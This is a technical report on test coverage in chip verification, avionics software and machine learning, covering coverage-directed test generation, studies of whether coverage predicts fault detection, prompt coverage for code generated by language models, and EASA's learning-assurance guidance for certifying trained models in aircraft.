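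The OpenTitan encryption block shows how slowly random runs can add coverage. Liu and colleagues started from 3,000 random runs, which had covered 227 of the 271 points. Another 20 runs of the same kind covered one more. One of the uncovered points needed a particular encryption mode, a 256-bit key and a key supplied directly by other hardware. A formal tool reached that combination in two clock cycles, but none of the 3,000 runs had included it.

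### Learning to steer the tests

Fine and Ziv tried to automate the step from a hole to new settings. They used a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node is a random variable and each arrow means that one variable directly influences another. Their network linked the generator's settings to the attributes of the coverage model. Once trained, it could work backwards from a desired point with Bayes' rule:

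P(settings | point) = P(point | settings) × P(settings) / P(point)

The network could suggest settings for a point that no test had reached, because it had learned about that point's command, response and processor from other combinations.

The main experiment used a storage control unit from an IBM mainframe. Its coverage model appears to be the one in Eder's lecture, although Fine and Ziv count 14 responses, which gives 13,888 combinations and the same 1,968 legal points. Fine and Ziv trained the network on 160 tests, each taking more than half an hour. Those tests covered 1,745 points and left 223 holes. They then divided the holes into random groups, used the network to produce a settings file for each group, ran one test per file and repeated the process. After 250 tests they had covered all 223 holes. An expert's best settings file covered about two thirds of them after more than 400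 tests. The comparison favours the network somewhat, because it could use a new file for every test, while the expert's tests all used the same file. Fine and Ziv acknowledge that a person could not realistically write so many files.

Liu and colleagues' 2026 method traces each hole back through the design to the test settings that could affect it, then searches those settings with Bayesian optimisation. This technique fits a quick statistical model to the results so far. For each untried combination of settings, the model predicts how useful a simulation would be and how uncertain that prediction is. The search mainly favours a high value of

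predicted usefulness + β × uncertainty

so a larger β encourages it to try less familiar settings. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of spending 20 more simulations on each of two OpenTitan blocks, the encryption block and a source of random numbers:

| Method | New points, encryption block (44 holes) | New points, random-number source (202 holes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random tests | 1 | 13 |
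| Random choice among relevant settings | 3 | 21 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 14 | 42 |

They then sorted the remaining holes, giving a β of 1.5 to those that seemed to need a long sequence of events and 0.35 to the others. Another 20 simulations of each block covered 20 more points in the encryption block, bringing it to the 96.31% given earlier, and 93 more in the random-number source, bringing it to 97.06%. But only three of the 20 points in the encryption block were search targets at the time. The other 17 were covered in the same runs, which used stress tests that exercise many functions at once. Each figure comes from a single trial, and there was no control group that had the second round without the sorting. The advantage over ordinary random tests looks real for these two blocks, but its size is uncertain.

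Other recent methods change other parts of the loop. Peng and colleagues adjust the constraint solver and choose which type of test to run next. Across five designs, coverage rose 1.43 to 2.82 times as fast as with the methods they compared against, though it reached only 79.5% on one processor core. Vedantam gives a language model the design's source code and the name of one hole, and asks for a test that reaches it. In 12 logged runs on three small designs, including the queue with two clocks, coverage started between 67% and 92% and reached 100% within eight rounds. Vedantam did not compare this with running more random tests. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes several similar systems, including Spec2Cov, which generates tests directly from the specification.

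Bennett and Eder found in 2025 that two decades of such research had little effect on industrial practice. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of comparing techniques and the expertise needed to use them. They also note that most studies aim only to reach each coverage point, although a team should ideally reach it several times by different routes.

### When the coverage model is wrong

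These methods assume that the list of coverage points is right. Litterick, a verification consultant, argues from experience on many projects that the lists are often wrong, and sorts the errors into deception, omission and fabrication. These names describe the effect on the reader, since the engineers rarely intend to mislead.

Deception is a mistake in the coverage code. For example, if the engineer typed `{[7:8]}` instead of `{8}` for the full queue, a write to a queue with seven words would count as a write to a full one. In one of Litterick's cases, a graphics design had to draw arcs, but the coverage model had no separate points for a length or radius of zero, and the tests never tried those values. After a review with the software team, the engineers added the points, widened the range of inputs to reach them, and found several important bugs.

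Omission means the coverage model lacks something it should contain. Litterick often sees models that record the contents of each transaction but nothing about timing. For a design with internal buffers, such a model might record every kind of packet but not whether a command to clear a buffer arrived while a packet was in it.

Fabrication means reporting coverage of something that did not happen. A test might write ten values to a configuration register while the design uses only one of them. If coverage is sampled at each write, the report shows ten configurations covered. Litterick recommends recording the value when the design uses it. Similarly, many coverage models count the reset at the start of a simulation as a test of resetting the design during operation.

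Such errors can survive for a long time because they don't make tests fail, as mistakes in the stimulus or a checker often do. An error that overstates coverage only raises the percentage, and teams usually study the holes rather than the points already marked as covered. Litterick suggests taking a few tests and comparing every coverage count with the simulation log. If a test sends ten packets to a switch and corrupts one, the coverage report should show ten packets, one of them corrupted.

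Part of this comparison can be automated. For one bus interface, Litterick's team identified about 40 rules relating coverage counts to the number of times particular checks had passed. For example, a value should not appear in more transactions than the corresponding check has examined. The team implemented only some of the rules, but those exposed a badly written check and misleading coverage.

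Comparing counts does not help with a case that nobody thought of, because a point missing from the model never shows up as a hole. Gluska reports that in the last six months before Banias went to manufacture, the team found 360 bugs in the design. Of these, 160 were in functions with no coverage points, mostly features, such as power saving, whose verification the team had postponed. Another 37 were in functions that had coverage, but in specific cases that the plan had overlooked, so the team had to find them by means other than studying holes. Studying the holes led the team to 19 bugs, 17 of them in a single complex unit.

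## What does each kind miss, and does either predict how many faults are found?

The two faulty queues showed that code coverage has no coverage point for a fault of omission, and functional coverage has none for an unintended function. Using both kinds still leaves gaps, because an unintended function may have no lines of its own. Suppose a specification gives a chip a reset command, number 5, but the code checks only the last four bits of each command. Command 21 then also resets the chip, because its last four bits are the same as those of 5. A test that sends command 5 runs every line involved, and no requirement mentions command 21, so both kinds of coverage can be complete without a test of command 21.

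### Reading the two figures together

Eder recommends measuring both kinds and interprets each combination of high and low figures. The last column of the table adds what an engineer would typically do next.

| Functional coverage | Code coverage | Interpretation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Verification work remains | Write and run more tests |
| Low | High | Sequences over several cycles, rare cases and combinations are still uncovered | Study the functional holes and aim tests at them |
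| High | Low | The verification plan or the functional coverage model is inadequate, or the design contains dead code | Trace each unexecuted line to a requirement, then extend the plan or remove the line |
| High | High | High confidence in quality | Test the checkers, for example with mutants |

Code coverage often rises before functional coverage, because a line counts as covered the first time it runs, whatever else is happening, while a functional point may need several events to happen at once. If a functional point is still uncovered after every line has run, the design may be missing a feature. For example, no test can cover the point "the queue refuses a write" if the queue never checks whether it is full.

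High functional coverage with low code coverage suggests that the functional coverage model is incomplete. An engineer who overlooks a feature while writing the plan will probably leave it out of the model too. Code coverage does not depend on the plan, so it can expose the oversight. Someone still has to work out why each unexecuted line was missed, which Eder considers the main manual work in code coverage.

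### How aviation uses structural coverage

Aviation has a formal procedure for investigating unexecuted code, set out in DO-178, the standard that developers of airborne software usually follow to gain approval. Hayhurst and colleagues explain DO-178B, and the current edition, DO-178C, keeps the same basic process. Engineers write tests from the requirements and confirm that every requirement has tests for both normal and abnormal inputs. They measure structural coverage only after this, to find out how much of the code those tests exercised.

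A safety assessment assigns the software a level, which determines how much coverage it needs. Level D software needs tests of its high-level requirements but no structural coverage. Level C needs statement coverage, level B also needs decision coverage, and level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, needs MC/DC as well. At level A, engineers must also do extra checks if the compiler produces machine code that they cannot trace to the source. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests that execute every source statement may execute 75% or less of the machine code.

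Tests written from the code do not satisfy the standard, even if they reach 100% coverage. A tester who starts from the code cannot notice a requirement the code doesn't implement. They may also record the code's output as the expected answer, and then the test will pass whether or not the code is right.

Requirements-based tests are not enough either, because programmers can implement the same requirement in different ways. In one of the tutorial's examples, software has to report when a traffic light is red. One programmer reads the red lamp directly, while another reports red when neither green nor yellow is on. The two versions agree in normal use, but if all three lamps fail, only the second reports red. An engineer working only from the requirement wouldn't know which version to expect, or that the second needs tests of how it combines two signals.

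When tests leave code unexecuted, the standard recognises four possible causes. If a test is missing, the engineers write one from the existing requirement. If a requirement is missing, they add it and write a test for it. Dead code is there by mistake and serves no requirement, like the queue's leftover command, so they remove it. Deactivated code is there on purpose but should not run in this configuration, for example because it supports equipment this aircraft lacks. The engineers must either show that it cannot run by accident or test it in the configuration that uses it.

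Structural coverage can also lead engineers to a fault in code that has already run. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the requirement is `A and (B xor C)`, where `xor` means "one or the other, but not both". The programmer types B instead of A, so the code computes `B and (B xor C)`. The first four rows below are the original tests.

| A | B | C | Required result | Result of the code |
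|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | True | False | False |
| True | False | False | False | False |
| True | True | False | True | True |
| True | True | True | False | False |
| True | False | True | True | False |

All four original tests pass, and together they achieve statement and decision coverage. They would also achieve MC/DC on correct code, under a common version of the rule that lets other conditions change if they cannot explain the change in the result. But they do not achieve it on the faulty code, where the `xor` affects the result only when B is true, so no test can show what it does when B is false. An engineer who returns to the requirement to write the missing test might choose the fifth row, which exposes the fault.

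The standard's rationale is that working tests of every requirement, together with structural coverage, give "a greater level of confidence" that there are no unintended functions. The reset command shows that this combination does not prove their absence.

### Does higher code coverage mean more faults found?

To find out whether coverage predicts fault finding, researchers usually take programs with known faults, assemble many test suites, and compare each suite's coverage with the share of faults it detects. Suite size complicates the comparison, because adding tests tends to raise both numbers.

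Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five open-source Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random suites of 3 to 3,000 tests from the developers' own tests, 1,000 for each combination of program and suite size, and used mutants as the faults. They measured the agreement between coverage and fault detection with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two rank the suites in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

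Without controlling for suite size, τ between coverage and the share of all mutants detected was 0.79 to 0.95. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was always lower, and usually low or moderate. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

They also calculated a second score, which counts only mutants on lines that the suite ran. Among suites of equal size, this score generally correlated weakly with coverage. But it leaves out the most direct benefit of coverage, since a suite can't detect a fault in a line it never runs. It is better read as a measure of how thoroughly a suite tests the code it reaches.

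The suites ranked in almost the same order whether measured by statement coverage, decision coverage or modified condition coverage, which is similar to MC/DC. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but should not be used as a quality target. They added that aviation's MC/DC requirement may increase costs without necessarily increasing quality.

Their data only weakly support that last point. Their random suites rarely reached very high coverage, whereas in aviation, tests written from the requirements must achieve complete coverage. Some earlier studies had found the benefit only at very high coverage. Stricter criteria also make no difference to most decisions. In a sample of level A avionics software that Hayhurst and colleagues cite, 16,491 of 20,256 Boolean expressions (81%) had only one condition, and for those MC/DC requires the same tests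 as decision coverage. The similar rankings may therefore be little evidence of how well MC/DC works on the complicated expressions for which it was designed.

At the same 2014 conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported nearly the opposite result. Across 250 Java projects, they found that statement coverage correlated strongly with mutant detection, and that adding suite size to coverage did not improve the prediction. Gopinath and Holmes later wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) with six other researchers to work out why published results conflicted.

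They argue that comparing random suites of equal size is the wrong experiment. Developers don't start with a target number of tests. They might set out to cover a new feature and end up with more tests and more detected faults. Holding the number of tests fixed then removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The number is also somewhat arbitrary, because a programmer can combine ten tests into one without changing what they check.

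There is a statistical problem too. Suppose a pool has N tests, of which K detect a particular fault. The probability that a random suite of n tests detects it is

p = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For one real fault, the pool had 6,068 tests and 23 of them detected it, so a random tenth of the pool detected the fault with probability 0.91. Since almost every suite succeeds, there is little variation left for any measure to predict. Chen and colleagues calculate that even a perfect predictor with normally distributed scores could have a correlation of only 0.56 with detection of that fault.

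The 0.56 ceiling applies to studies of whether a suite detects one particular fault. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the share of thousands of mutants that a suite detected, so the ceiling does not apply to their results, but the objections to fixing suite size do.

Chen and colleagues then ran a different experiment on 231 real faults from Java programs. They went through the existing tests in random order and kept a test only if it raised coverage, repeating this 100 times for each fault. On average, the resulting suites were more likely to detect the fault than random suites of the same size. Until coverage was complete, choosing tests by coverage worked at least as well as choosing them by the number of mutants they detected.

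Once a suite reached full coverage, coverage could no longer guide test selection, but mutants still could. The best strategy was to select tests by coverage first and then by mutants. When Chen and colleagues cut suites down to only the tests needed for coverage, the suites lost much of their ability to detect faults, whereas most suites cut down using mutants kept it. These findings and the 2014 results support using coverage to choose the next test, but they give little reason to treat 100% coverage as a sign that testing is finished.

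### Tests generated only to raise coverage

If a standard requires coverage, a company may be tempted to let a tool generate whatever tests raise it. Gay, Staats and colleagues examined this practice in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, using seven systems: four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. They used a model checker to find an input sequence for each coverage point, removed redundant tests, and compared the resulting suites with random suites that had the same total number of steps.

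Each system had 250 mutants. The table gives the median share of them detected by a checker that compares the system's outputs with the expected values. Observable MC/DC is stricter than MC/DC because it also requires each condition's effect to have a path to an output.

| System | Tests for MC/DC | Random tests, same size | Tests for observable MC/DC | Random tests, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
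| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 90.1% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% | 97.5% | 77.4% |
| Cockpit display 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| Cockpit display 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 2.0% |
| Infusion manager | 31.6% | 11.3% | 43.3% | 12.1% |
| Infusion alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 58.3% | 15.4% |

On all four avionics systems, tests generated for MC/DC detected fewer mutants than random tests did. The gap was sometimes wider for weaker criteria. On the first cockpit display, tests generated for decision coverage detected 13.1% of the mutants, while random tests detected 32.2%.

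The tests missed faults mainly because the errors never reached an output. When the checker also had access to every internal variable, the MC/DC tests for the first cockpit display detected 88.6% of the mutants instead of 18.6%. The tests had exercised the faulty logic, but later calculations hid the result. Observable MC/DC addresses this problem directly, which explains its much better figures.

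The other three systems show the opposite weakness. Random inputs seldom brought them into the states that mattered, and random tests reached at most about 70% of their decision coverage points. The model checker could find inputs that reached the rest. Even so, the MC/DC tests detected fewer than half of the mutants in each of these systems.

Gay and colleagues also used coverage as the aviation standard intends, to assess tests generated by other means. They generated random tests, then kept a subset that preserved MC/DC. Compared with purely random suites of equal size, these subsets ranged from 0.4 percentage points worse to 5.3 points better. The benefit is small, but this method avoids the large losses on the avionics systems.

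The infusion pump also came with ten real faults. On these, the coverage-directed tests did up to 93.4% worse than random tests, measured by the share of tests that failed. One fault was that the pump had no way to handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion. Mutation tools rarely produce such faults of omission because they mostly alter existing code. Studies that rely on mutants may therefore make code coverage look better than it would on real faults.

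### Coverage of a prompt

Evidence on functional coverage is harder to collect because each team writes its own list of coverage points. Intel's Banias team counted the bugs it found by studying coverage holes, but had no similar project without functional coverage for comparison.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) compares specification-based and code-based guidance on the same programs. A language model writes the programs from prompts, so each prompt serves as the specification. Prompt coverage is the share of the prompt's requirements that the tests cover. It is a kind of functional coverage in which a tool extracts the requirements from ordinary prose and a language model labels each test with the requirements it covers.

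A program first splits the prompt into requirements, roughly one per sentence. The method then measures how surprising a test is to a language model that has read the prompt. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. For a test T made of tokens t₁ to tₙ and a set of requirements R, the surprise is

H(T | R) = −(1/n) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁, R)

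Tambon and colleagues call this entropy. It is low if the model finds the test likely given the requirements. The next step is to make the model concentrate on one requirement, Rᵢ, and measure again. The test covers Rᵢ if

H(T | R, with extra attention on Rᵢ) − H(T | R) < τ

where the threshold τ is zero or slightly negative. The idea is that concentrating on a relevant requirement makes the test less surprising, while concentrating on an irrelevant one distracts the model.

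The extra attention comes from a technique called spotlighting. As a language model processes each token, attention weights determine how much each earlier token influences the result. Spotlighting raises the weights on one requirement towards a target share of the total attention, 10% in these experiments. If a requirement had 4% of the attention, the method would multiply its weights by 2.5. After the model rescaled all the weights to add up to 100%, the requirement would have about 9.4%.

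The formula was unreliable for long tests, so in their experiments Tambon and colleagues asked the model whether the test follows from the requirements and measured only the probability of a token meaning "yes". If spotlighting raised this probability from 0.70 to 0.80, for example, the surprise would fall from 0.36 to 0.22. Spotlighting also adds noise, so they chose τ by trying values on a small set of examples.

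Their main illustration is a function called `rounded_avg`. The prompt asks for the average of the integers from n to m, rounded to the nearest integer and converted to binary. If n is greater than m, the function must return −1. A faulty version, shown here in outline, omits the last rule:

```
rounded_avg(n, m):
    total = 0
    for each integer k from n to m:
        total = total + k
    return binary(round(total / (m - n + 1)))
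```

One test uses the numbers 1 to 5 and another uses 7 to 13. Both pass, and each reaches 100% statement coverage by itself. A third test calls the function with 7 and 5 and expects −1. The faulty code returns binary zero, so the test exposes the fault. But it runs no new statement, so a statement coverage tool would treat it as redundant. In the prompt coverage results, only the third test covers the rule about n being greater than m, so without it that rule would appear as a hole.

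In the same example, the method counts the sentence about rounding and binary as covered by the first two tests, but their averages are exactly 3 and 10, so neither test requires rounding. A version that always rounded down would pass all three tests with 100% prompt coverage. An engineer writing a functional coverage model by hand could define a separate point for averages that are not whole numbers.

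Tambon and colleagues tested whether the measure helps find faults, using two sets of Python problems, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench. They collected faulty solutions written by language models, keeping those whose faults a random set of existing tests had missed. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, then wrote additional tests. In one condition it received the faulty code with the unexecuted lines marked, and in the other the prompt with the uncovered requirements marked.

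| Problem set | Outcome | Guided by code coverage | Guided by prompt coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (88 faults) | Triggered | 54 (61%) | 81 (92%) |
| | Detected | 16 (18%) | 43 (49%) |
| LiveCodeBench (68 faults) | Triggered | 35 (51%) | 52 (76%) |
| | Detected | 16 (24%) | 39 (57%) |

A test triggers a fault if it makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. It detects the fault if its expected answer is also right, so that it fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one. Prompt coverage led to more than twice as many detections as code coverage on both sets, but code coverage led to nine detections that prompt coverage missed. Together they detected 47 of the 88 faults in one set and 44 of the 68 in the other.

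The experiment does not show how much of this advantage came from measuring coverage. The model in the code condition was reading a faulty program and may have taken its expected answers from it. The results on HumanEval+ are consistent with this, since the code-guided tests triggered 54 faults but detected only 16. The aviation standard avoids this danger by deriving tests from requirements. A third condition that gave the model the prompt with no requirements marked would have separated the benefit of reading the specification from the benefit of knowing which parts were uncovered.

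Another difficulty is that the method uses a change in a language model's probabilities to determine what counts as covered. In conventional functional coverage, by contrast, an engineer can inspect the rule for each point and compare it with a simulation log. Tambon and colleagues acknowledge that the change in probabilities may capture coverage only partially and that attention may not reflect a model's reasoning. One of the two judges, Qwen2.5-Coder, belongs to the same family as the models that generated the solutions. If the judge and those models make the same error about a requirement, the code could be wrong and the coverage report could still look complete.

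The choice of judge also affected how well the measure predicted detection. In a statistical model of HumanEval+ suites with three tests, going from no prompt coverage to full coverage raised the probability of detecting a fault by 39 percentage points with Qwen2.5-Coder as judge and by 15 with Google's Gemma3. On LiveCodeBench the increases were 7 and 9 points. These increases shrank as suites grew, partly because large suites already detected most faults.

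Both problem sets contain short, self-contained tasks with fairly clear prompts. A long requirements document would have more cross-references and exceptions, so splitting it into sentences would be less likely to produce sensible coverage points.

### What chip projects report

Chip makers have used both kinds of coverage for decades, so their results are one place to look for the effect. Siemens EDA, which sells chip design software, runs a regular survey with the Wilson Research Group that tracks first-silicon success, among other measures. A chip achieves first-silicon success when its first manufactured version is good enough to go into production without another round of design and manufacture.

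In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. Wilson Research Group's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) reported that the 2024 figure was the lowest in two decades. SemiWiki gives 24% for the 2022 survey.

These figures do not show that coverage has stopped working. The survey changed its recruitment method in 2024, so the fall from 24% may partly reflect a different group of people. The method was the same in 2024 and 2026, but Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that more of the 2026 participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), which summarises answers from 604 participants, warns against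 treating its findings as independent causal claims. It identifies growing interactions between hardware, software, power and security as a likely source of risk.

Even a breakdown of success by coverage method would be hard to interpret. Teams with the most complicated chips have the most reason to measure coverage carefully, and they are also the most likely to need a second version. Coverage could therefore correlate with failure in a survey even if it prevented many faults.

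## Why does code coverage say little about a trained model, and what do aviation certifiers ask for instead?

Implementation coverage, as described so far, counts parts of something a person wrote, but most of a trained model was not written by anyone. Suppose a manufacturer uses a neural network to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network computes its answer from a large set of numbers called weights, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the answers match a set of examples. The network is a learned component, a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training.

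Say this network takes ten inputs, such as the aircraft's weight, the wind and the outside temperature. It has two layers of 50 units each, and one last unit that gives the altitude. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results together with one more number, called a bias, and passes on the sum. If the sum is negative, it passes on zero. The phrase "the implementation" could then refer to any of four things:

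| Meaning | In the altitude network | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | The program that does the multiplying and adding for each new input | Programmers |
| Architecture | Ten inputs, two layers of 50 units, one output | Engineers, before training |
| Weights | 3,151 numbers, counting the biases | The training procedure |
| Training data and procedure | Example flights with suitable altitudes, and the program that adjusts the weights | The people who collect the examples and write the training program |

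### One test, 100% coverage

A code coverage tool works on the inference code, which for this network could be as short as

```
predict(x):
    for each layer:
        for each unit j in the layer:
            s = bias of unit j
            for each input i of unit j:
                s = s + weight[j][i] * x[i]
            if s < 0:
                s = 0
            y[j] = s
        x = y
    return x
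```

For a single flight, the multiplication line runs 3,050 times. The `if` takes both branches as long as one unit has a negative sum and another does not, and with 101 units, almost any input meets that condition. So one test gives 100% statement and branch coverage. It also gives 100% MC/DC, since every decision in the code has only one condition.

The same test also reaches 100% coverage on an untrained network, whose recommendations are worthless. If the starting weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, each unit in the first layer has an even chance of a negative sum. Coverage would fall short only if all 50 sums had the same sign, and the chance of that is about 2 in 10^15.

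Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, make the same point about structural coverage in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025). They write that "100% coverage can be obtained with a single test case" because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. In some large networks, each input passes through only part of the weights, so full coverage would take more than one test. Even then, running every part would not show that any part computes the right thing.

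Code coverage is still useful for the inference code. In a real product, that code also has to handle missing sensor readings and out-of-range values. As in any other program, a coverage hole there means that the tests never ran some of the code.

### What code coverage relies on

Covering branches is useful because a branch divides the inputs into groups that the program treats differently. In the queue, testing one write to a full queue is informative about others because they all take the same path through the code. The altitude network branches only where a unit replaces a negative sum with zero. Each pattern of zeros among the 100 units in the two main layers is a different path, so there could be up to 2^100 paths, or about 10^30. Within one pattern the network is a weighted sum, so nearby inputs are treated similarly. But nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of the patterns,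 and the border between two patterns need not match a distinction that matters in flight. Researchers have responded by defining coverage on the values of the units instead of on the code.

Code coverage also relies on being able to trace each piece of code to a requirement. The line `if count == 8` is there because of the rule about full queues, but no such rule explains a weight of −0.31 between two units. Changing that weight would slightly shift the recommendation for many flights, and no requirement singles out any of them. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee writing an aviation standard for machine learning, describes a learned design as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

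Finally, a reviewer has to be able to interpret whatever the tests left unexecuted. For ordinary code, DO-178C gives four possible explanations, from a missing test to dead code. The network has no unexecuted lines. The reviewer could look instead for a unit that output zero in every test, but would find a row of weights and a bias. That unit might be zero for all valid flights, or it might become active on a rare one and change the recommendation. For a network this small, a formal tool could probably determine which. It would not show what the unit is for, so the reviewer would still have to guess whether to add a test, add a requirement or remove the unit.

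The queue's leftover debugging command had its own lines of code, so code coverage exposed it by showing that ordinary tests never ran those lines. If training gave the altitude network an unwanted response to some mix of wind and temperature, that response would come from the same weights as every other recommendation, so there would be no unexecuted lines to reveal it.

### When examples replace the specification

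Functional coverage measures testing against a specification, but engineers often use machine learning because they can't write a complete one. A landing aid, for example, might have to find the runway in a camera image. Engineers can specify the distances, the weather and the accuracy, but not which arrangements of pixels are runways, so people mark the runway in thousands of images and the network learns from those. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, accepts in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that the usual flow of requirements from system to component may not fully describe such behaviour (EASA, 2026).

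A functional coverage model for the landing aid can have coverage points for distance and weather, but not for anything that exists only in the labels. If the people labelling the images treated closed runways as open, the test set would probably contain the same mistake as the training set, and the network could pass every test while guiding aircraft towards closed runways. The checker for the landing aid compares each output with a person's label, rather than with a written rule as the queue's checker did.

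Trained models vary in how much of their specification is missing. If the altitude network imitates an existing algorithm that is too slow to run in flight, engineers can use that algorithm to compute the expected answer for any input. This gives them a nearly complete specification of the network, although the algorithm may be wrong.

### Learning assurance

EASA replaces the usual process with learning assurance, which it set out in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The aim is adequate confidence that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements and handles inputs it has not seen before. The paper lists objectives, each with "anticipated means of compliance". EASA describes these as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. They cover AI that assists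 people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2).

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA draws a W. The extra V is for training a model and verifying it, before anyone turns it into aircraft software. According to Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), the W came out of an earlier joint project on neural networks. Its steps are roughly these:

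1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component and define its operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work.
2. They collect, label and prepare data, and divide it into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the architecture and the training method, and set acceptable levels of error.
4. They train the model and use the validation set to compare versions.
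5. They evaluate the chosen version on the test set.
6. They convert the trained model into software or hardware that can run on the aircraft.
7. They evaluate the converted model on the test set again, and then test it together with its sensors and the rest of the system.
8. They review the data and the verification work for completeness.
9. They verify the component's requirements in the full system.

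For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data points with the other two sets. If the team changes the data or the training settings after a poor result in step 5, it may also need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

This process still includes requirements-based testing. EASA expects an analysis confirming that test cases cover every requirement, and an evaluation of the model over all pairs of parameters in the operational design domain. Both are forms of functional coverage. The inference code also goes through the ordinary software process, which includes structural coverage. EASA notes that some hardware used to run networks, such as graphics processors, will need guidance that does not exist yet.

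### Complete data and representative data

EASA asks for data that are both complete and representative, and these requirements can conflict. Data are complete if they include all the conditions in the operational design domain, and representative if they include those conditions in the right proportions, with each item sampled independently.

Suppose one landing in 1,000 takes place at night in snow. A representative set of 10,000 images would then contain about ten images of such landings, too few to learn from or to measure an error rate. If the team adds 500 more, the set is more complete, but snowy nights make up almost 5% of it, so the average error rate over the set would no longer estimate the error rate in service. The team could report an error rate for each condition separately, or weight the conditions by how often they occur in service.

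One way EASA suggests to check completeness is to divide the domain into cells and count the data points in each. Standard statistical tests can check representativeness by comparing the distribution of altitude or image brightness in the data with the distribution expected in operation. This is harder for the content of images, and EASA concedes that nobody can codify every possible background. A data set can be complete only relative to a list of conditions that somebody has to think of. MLEAP, a European research project that studied these methods for EASA, concluded that completeness has to be assessed case by case, which usually takes extensive expert judgement.

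### Evidence about inputs nobody tested

A model generalises if it does about as well on new inputs as on the ones used in development. EASA asks for a quantified bound on the difference, G, known as the generalisation gap. One of the formulas in the concept paper uses the number of training examples, N, and the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of examples that a type of model could sort into two groups in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ,

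G < √( (d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

For a model type with d = 1,000, trained on 100,000 examples, and with δ set to 5%, the bound is 0.23, so a model with a 2% error rate in training might have an error rate of up to 25% in service. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 125 million examples. EASA acknowledges that for neural networks these bounds are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

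It suggests using a large separate test set in the meantime, because bounds obtained this way need not depend on the complexity of the model. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives an idea of the numbers. With n independent test inputs, the measured error rate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least

1 − 2e^(−2nε²)

For ε = 0.01 and a probability of 95%, n is about 18,400, whether the model has three thousand weights or three billion. This is much more practical, but the bound holds only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in service, with each kind of input in the same proportion.

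EASA also asks for evidence that the model is stable, meaning that small disturbances such as sensor noise don't change its output too much anywhere in the domain, and that it is robust in adverse conditions. The robustness tests include fog and snow, inputs from outside the domain, and "adversarial" cases that no requirement suggests but that might disrupt the model's behaviour. Formal methods may help to find such cases, though EASA says these methods currently seem limited to the neighbourhood of particular inputs.

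### Is the deployed model still the same model?

The computers that train a network are usually much more powerful than the one on the aircraft, so engineers may remove connections or store the weights less precisely. For example, a weight of 0.300 stored in steps of 1/128 becomes 0.297. Many such small differences add up across the network, and an output near a threshold can cross it as a result.

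EASA requires applicants to identify every conversion and set tolerances for the difference between the trained and deployed models' outputs. Applicants then run the test set on the deployed model and explain any discrepancy. An optimisation that changes the model's behaviour belongs in the training half of the W, where they have to verify the changed model. Applicants must also account for differences in mathematical libraries and hardware, unless they do the complete verification on the aircraft's computer.

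This step has a clearer pass criterion than the rest of the process because the deployed model is checked against the trained one. It does not catch faults introduced in training, since a deployed model that reproduces them still passes.

### From guidance to rules

EASA intended the concept paper as a basis for regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, in which examples come without answers. It is a generic framework for Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned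 a second proposal for 2026 to apply it to the rules of each branch of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, and to Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present.

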